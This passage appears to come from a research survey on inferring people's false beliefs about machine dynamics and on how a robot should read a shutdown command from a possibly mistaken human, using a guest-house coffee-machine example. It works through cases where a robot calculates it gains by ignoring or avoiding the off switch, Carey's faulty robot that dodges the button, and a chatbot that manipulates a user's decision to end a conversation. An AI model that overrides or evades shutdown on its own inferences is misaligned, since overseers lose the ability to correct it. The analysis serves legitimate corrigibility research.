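In one of their tests, the person runs a business like a bakery. Each day she decides how much to make of three products, without knowing how much she will sell. Unsold stock costs money to store, and running out drives customers away. The assistant doesn't know how much she cares about each of these problems. She plans as though demand will be its mean plus b standard deviations, where b is an unknown bias. If b is positive, she is too optimistic about sales, and if it is negative, too pessimistic.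 Demand is part of the dynamics, so b describes a false belief about T.

Over 20 simulated runs of 50 days each, people with this advising assistant earned an average reward of 185.5, compared with 123.7 for people working alone. An assistant that watched for a while, inferred the reward and bias, and then took over earned 165.6 at best. One that knew the true reward and made all the decisions earned 187.6. The advising assistant did better when it inferred the bias b than when it assumed that everyone was optimistic, that everyone was pessimistic or that nobody was biased.

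The assistant can separate b from the person's wants because it makes the strong assumption that she plans as if demand will exactly match her expectation. Someone who expects to sell exactly six loaves has no reason to bake eight, however much she hates losing customers, unless she is stocking up for a later day. So if average demand is six and she regularly bakes eight, the assistant will infer that she overestimates demand. But a real baker might expect six and bake two more to be safe. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the model of the person is wrong, and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely.

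Advice limits the harm from such errors, since the person can ignore a bad suggestion. But she judges suggestions by her own beliefs, so a pessimistic baker will turn down good advice to bake more, and one with mistaken beliefs may accept advice she should reject.

### What each method relies on

| Work | What separates wants from beliefs | Tested on | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | The person knows the true dynamics | Simulated travellers | The robot takes her false belief for a fact |
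| Reddy and colleagues | Several tasks with known rewards, and beliefs close to reality | Simulated people and 12 players | Slow reactions look like a false belief |
| Wei and colleagues | Her beliefs probably fit the recorded results | Simulated experts | The robot mistakes a false belief for an unusual taste |
| Kwon and colleagues | A small family of models explains every trial | Simulated agents | The real agent is outside the family |
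| De Peuter and Kaski | One bias parameter and a fixed rule for planning | Simulated people | Ordinary caution looks like optimism |

### People who learn during the study

All five methods assume that the person's beliefs stay the same while the robot collects its data. Suppose the robot asks the woman for frothed milk on 20 mornings. For the first ten, she has the two buttons mixed up and presses left nine times. Then she reads the manual and presses left only once in the next ten. Her belief gap changes from 0.8 to −0.8. If the robot pools the 20 mornings, it will find that she presses each button half the time and conclude that she has no idea what they do, which was never true.

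Reddy and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume a person's beliefs are stable if they have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. The ratings above give this some support, since players tended to disagree that they improved over time when playing unassisted.

Transfer makes the problem harder because it hides the evidence that would correct a false belief. While the robot swaps the woman's presses, the machine appears to work just as she expects. If she then reads the manual and starts pressing the right button for frothed milk, the robot will swap that press too, and she will get black coffee and could reasonably conclude that the manual was wrong.

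Players' learning can also confound the evaluation of a method. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, describes a related study in which 12 people had to keep the lander level. The assistant estimated how much each player underestimated the lander's tilt and exaggerated an on-screen tilt indicator to compensate. The assistant needed data from unassisted play, so every player received assistance second, after more practice. The average tilt was significantly smaller with assistance. Reddy argues that practice was not the main reason, because performance was roughly flat before the assistance began and improved sharply once it did.

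### Tests on people outside small control tasks

According to Reddy and colleagues, earlier work by Rafferty and co-authors inferred students' false beliefs from their actions in settings such as educational games, and used them to generate personalized hints and feedback. Such hints try to correct the mistake, whereas transfer compensates for it. The algorithm could only choose among a fixed list of candidate beliefs, but a teacher often knows in advance which mistakes are common.

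More recent work models a wider range of beliefs and biases. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to infer, from what a person sees and does, several connected beliefs that can change over time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses biases in what people attend to, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with biased beliefs. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that estimates a person's reward together with the cost to her of acquiring information. Without an estimate of that cost, a robot could attribute a false belief to a person who ignores a fact because it is too much trouble to find out. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) concerns people who evaluate an AI system from partial observations,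 but it takes the function that describes their beliefs as given.

It is still unclear whether any of these newer methods can recover what real people believe about the dynamics outside small control tasks. A major obstacle is that researchers usually have nothing to check the estimates against. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* notes that ground truth about people's changing beliefs is often unavailable. Reddy writes that the players' improvement in his studies might have come from something other than more accurate beliefs, and suggests experiments that measure beliefs more directly.

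One way around this is to control what people know. In a navigation study that Reddy describes, players did not know where certain landmarks were. The assistant learned this from their behaviour, stopped mentioning those landmarks, and helped the players reach their goal faster. To run a similar test for dynamics, researchers could give half the participants a manual in which the coffee machine's buttons are swapped, then check whether the two groups' estimated beliefs differ in the expected direction.

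## Reading a shutdown command from a human who may be mistaken

Estimating what a person believes about a machine usually takes many observations, but when someone presses a robot's off switch, the robot has to respond to that single observation. The person may have pressed the switch because she doesn't want the robot to do what it is about to do, or because she mistakenly expects it to do something else.

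In the earlier guest house example, four guests in five want milky coffee, the right cup is worth 4 and the wrong one is worth −6. The robot knows that the left button makes milky coffee (φ = 1) and proposes to use it. With probability m, the guest believes the opposite. She knows her own taste and decides sensibly given her belief.

Two kinds of guest will press the switch. One is a black-coffee drinker who knows the machine, with probability 0.2(1 − m). The other is a milk drinker who has the buttons the wrong way round, with probability 0.8m. By Bayes' rule,

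Pr(she dislikes the real outcome | she presses the switch) = 0.2(1 − m) / (0.2 + 0.6m).

| m | Chance that she presses the switch | Chance that she dislikes the real outcome, if she does | Value of making the coffee anyway | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 | −6.0 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.69 | −2.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.0 | −1.00 |

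When she presses the switch, the odds that she is mistaken quadruple, because milk drinkers are four times as common as black-coffee drinkers. If m is above 3/11 (about 0.27), the robot expects more value from making the coffee than from obeying.

Δ changes sign at the same point. Waiting for the guest changes the outcome only when she presses the switch, which prevents an expected harm of 1.2(1 − m) but also an expected good of 3.2m. So Δ = 1.2 − 4.4m. If the robot would do better to ignore her refusal, it also has no reason to ask.

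More generally, suppose a share ℓ of guests would like the result, which is worth g to them and costs the others h. The robot expects to gain by ignoring the switch when

m/(1 − m) > (1 − ℓ)h / (ℓg).

If the loss from serving the wrong cup were 60 instead of 6, m would have to exceed 0.79 before the robot preferred to ignore the switch. This gives some support to the suggestion in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that "near-corrigible" behaviour may still protect people against the most catastrophic outcomes, although the robot has to know that the stakes are high. The protection weakens as the robot becomes surer of her taste. With the loss back at 6, a robot that is 99% sure she takes milk will prefer to ignore the switch once m exceeds 0.015.

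### Two ways to misread a refusal

A robot that assumes everyone shares its model of the machine sets m to 0. When a guest presses the switch, it becomes certain that she drinks black coffee. If m is really 0.2, obeying her is still the best choice, so the misreading does no harm until the robot acts on this conclusion. Suppose it now offers to press the right-hand button, which makes black coffee. Half the guests who refused the first cup drink milk, so black coffee is worth −1 on average to those who refused. Asking first doesn't protect the milk drinkers, because they think the right-hand button makes milky coffee and will allow it. Their approval then seems to confirm that they drink black coffee, at least until they taste it.

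A person can mislead a robot in the same way by writing down a reward. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. The paper shows that no reward function produces the outcome she wants in both her model and the agent's, and concludes that it no longer makes sense to look for her "true" reward. This example depends on attaching the reward to the switches, since the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. A reward for the end state itself would be correct in both models, just as milky coffee is worth 4 to a milk drinker whichever button made it. The paper proposes instead that the robot work out which states she expected it to reach or avoid. That is sensible either way, because those expectations carry over from her model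 to the robot's.

The robot can also make the opposite error and trust its own model too much. Suppose someone has repaired the machine and swapped the buttons, so that the left one now makes black coffee. All the guests know this, but the robot is still certain that the left button makes milky coffee. Four guests in five now press the switch. The robot can explain this only by raising its estimate of m, and a refusal rate of 0.8 fits m = 1 exactly. It concludes that every guest has the buttons the wrong way round and ignores them all, and the average cup is worth −4. It would have seen the same refusals if it had been right and all the guests had been wrong. The robot could settle the question by looking into a cup, but it sees no reason to check because it is already certain.

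A little doubt would prevent this. A robot that gave φ = 1 a probability of 0.99 and assumed m = 0.3 would, on average, start to think it was mistaken after about 16 of these guests.

### What Milli and Carey tested

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that acts on its estimate of θ, and it earned more reward than a robot that always obeys. When the human was less rational, its lead was eventually larger, but it took longer to develop because her orders were noisier evidence about θ.

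Such a robot follows an order only if some possible reward would make the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so one of the outer actions is always at least as good as the middle one, and the robot never follows an order to take the middle one.

The three actions are unspecified, but shutting down could easily be the middle one. Suppose the robot represents taste as a single number, positive for milk and negative for black coffee, and gives being off a value of zero. Then one of the two coffee buttons always looks better than stopping. If a guest pressed the off switch because the machine was leaking, the robot would have to treat the press as a mistake.

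Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a wrong value of β, which measures how erratic the human is. A wrong β only rescales the estimate of a robot that uses the θ under which her orders are most probable, so that robot's behavior doesn't change. The optimal robot's behavior can change because it also uses a prior. Neither robot is protected against the human's false beliefs. For example, a guest who mixes up the buttons chooses as if β were negative, which reverses the estimate.

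Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need a shutdown button most when the robot's model is wrong, whereas the theorems assume it is right. In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between an action worth 1 and one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with even odds. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot takes the second action whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the action yields −50. This brings the expected total to about −1.05 at best. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

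The sign error affects the reward, while the robot still predicts the world correctly. Carey also gives one example of an error about the world. It targets the test in which Milli and colleagues' robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model fits the orders. The human keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as a single action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The robot sees her make the same choice every time, finds her perfectly predictable, and stops obeying. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every shutdown order from then on.

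A robot that is wrong about φ and mixes up the buttons could pass the same test. Suppose a user who likes milky coffee keeps ordering it to use the button that makes milky coffee. The robot thinks that button makes black coffee, so it concludes that she likes black coffee. It still predicts her orders correctly and uses the correct button, because its two errors cancel out. But if it has to make her coffee by hand, it will make black coffee.

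| Work | Error | What the error concerns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Missing features | Reward | Robot obeys too little and may do worse than one that always obeys |
| Milli and colleagues | Irrelevant features | Reward | Robot obeys more |
| Milli and colleagues | Wrong β | How the human chooses | None for a maximum-likelihood robot, but the optimal robot may act differently |
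| Carey | Sign error | Reward | Robot ignores orders, including shutdown |
| Carey | Two actions treated as one | The world | Robot passes the test, then ignores orders |

The independent rounds in Milli and colleagues' experiments leave no room for errors about the world.

### Obeying every refusal

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ever ignore a shutdown command. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Milli and colleagues for the view that this behavior is desirable and Carey for the view that it is a flaw.

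The table below roughly compares the options in the guest house example. In the first column, the robot is right about the machine and m is 0.3. In the second, the robot is wrong about the machine and every guest knows how it works. In both columns, guests believe the robot's explanations nine times in ten, and the values are averages per guest.

| Response | Robot right, m = 0.3 | Robot wrong, guests right |
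|---|---|---|
| Obey every refusal | 1.88 | 0.8 |
| Explain after a refusal and ask again | 2.74 | −3.52 |
| Show every guest a test cup, then ask | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Act on the inferred reward | 2.0 | −4.0 |

The main advantage of obedience is that the robot needs neither an estimate of m nor a correct model of the machine. In Carey's example, if a programmer hard-codes the faulty robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action first and shutdown second. She gets 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

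*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. The robot should never block a commanded shutdown or cause one that nobody commanded. The separate reward for deferring in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is another way to make a robot wait regardless of what it thinks the human believes.

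Hard-coding works only while the robot can't avoid the button. In Carey's next example, the faulty robot avoids it by taking a route where the button isn't available. If the designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the total is 0. If they give it exactly the reward it would expect from continuing from the button, it accepts the button if avoiding it would slightly lower its reward, but avoids it if doing so would slightly raise its reward, for instance by letting it use the button's parts for something else. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to damage the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward, prior or list of actions is wrong.

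Obedience harms the milk drinkers who have the buttons the wrong way round. At m = 0.3, they make up 24% of guests, and each loses a cup worth 4. They never taste the coffee they stopped, so they don't discover their mistake, and someone staying all week could refuse it every morning.

Obeying commands doesn't prevent harm from mistaken approvals either. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a robot's policy has non-negative expected value for the human under three conditions:

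- *Obedience*: the robot always shuts down when she asks.
- *Vigilance*: she asks whenever, given her information, continuing is worse than stopping.
- *Caution*: stopping does no harm on average.

A human can stop the robot too often and still count as vigilant, as when a milk drinker mistakenly stops it from making her a milky coffee, but a black-coffee drinker who lets it make her one is not vigilant. Whether stopping is cautious also depends on the dynamics. Switching off an espresso machine is usually harmless, but a robot carrying a full pot of boiling water would have to know how to stop safely.

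The robot can obey the guest's refusal without deciding why she refused. It can stop and leave open whether she likes black coffee or is mistaken.

### Explaining and asking again

If the robot explains what the left button does, a mistaken milk drinker may change her answer. At m = 0.3, the probability that she would dislike the result is only 0.37 after a first refusal. If the robot explains and she refuses again, the probability rises to 0.85, because most of the mistaken guests have changed their answer by then. The robot should then obey her, and it would still have reason to obey a second refusal if m were as high as 0.78.

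Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot is more responsive to people when it treats their actions as deliberate messages, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This approach seems well suited to cases where a person refuses a second time, after an explanation.

However, explaining only after a refusal is biased toward approval. It corrects milk drinkers who wrongly refuse but not black-coffee drinkers who wrongly accept, so the robot never loses an approval by explaining. If every guest heard and believed the explanation before deciding, the average value would be 3.2. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that even a robot that meets their three conditions may manipulate people in other ways, if its other actions do enough good to compensate. It may therefore be hard to separate explanation from pressure, especially if the robot earns reward only when it is allowed to proceed.

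The larger danger is that the robot may be wrong. If the buttons have been swapped and guests believe the robot's explanation nine times in ten, it talks most of the milk drinkers into accepting black coffee. The average falls to −3.52, whereas obeying would have earned 0.8. At m = 0.3, explaining is better than obeying only if the robot is wrong about the machine less than one time in six.

Showing guests a test cup avoids this problem, because the cup will convince them only if the robot is right. The robot will also find out if it is wrong. The test wastes a cup of coffee, and many actions have no small, reversible version to try first. The robot could also ask the guest what she expected the left button to do, in line with Mechergui and Sreedharan's proposal. If she answers "black coffee", the robot learns that they disagree about the machine, but not who is right.

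All this takes time and attention, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free human feedback among the assumptions behind the reassuring results about deference. The robot may also be able to convey only part of what it knows, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that this can make it defer less than if it couldn't communicate at all. If the guest presses the switch in an emergency, the robot should stop before explaining anything.

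### Acting on the inferred reward

The robot could instead treat the refusal as evidence about her taste, combine it with its own beliefs about the machine, and do whatever then looks best. This resembles internal-to-real transfer, in which a robot replaces a person's action with one that will do what she meant. Milli and colleagues' result implies that, if all the robot's models are correct, it will do at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys.

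People would clearly want a robot to ignore some shutdown commands, such as one from a toddler in a self-driving car. Relying on obedience also requires constant supervision. Carey and Everitt define a robot as *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever the human's information makes stopping the better choice, whether or not she asks. Such a robot can be useful without supervision.

But their definition also allows worrying behaviour. In their running example, a chatbot manipulates a user's decision about whether to end the conversation and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It counts as shutdown aligned because it has worked out what the user really wants and stops when it should. If it had misjudged those wishes, none of the user's instructions would work as intended.

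In the guest house, a robot that acts on the inferred reward relies on its estimates of φ, m and how many guests take milk. An error in any of them can lead it to ignore a valid command. Milli and colleagues also say that robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders in the long term, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

At m = 0.3, ignoring refusals gains 0.12 per guest over obeying when the robot is right about the machine, and loses 4.8 when the robot is wrong and the guests are right. Ignoring refusals would therefore be worthwhile only if the robot is wrong less than about 2.4% of the time. At m = 0.5, the limit is about 17%.
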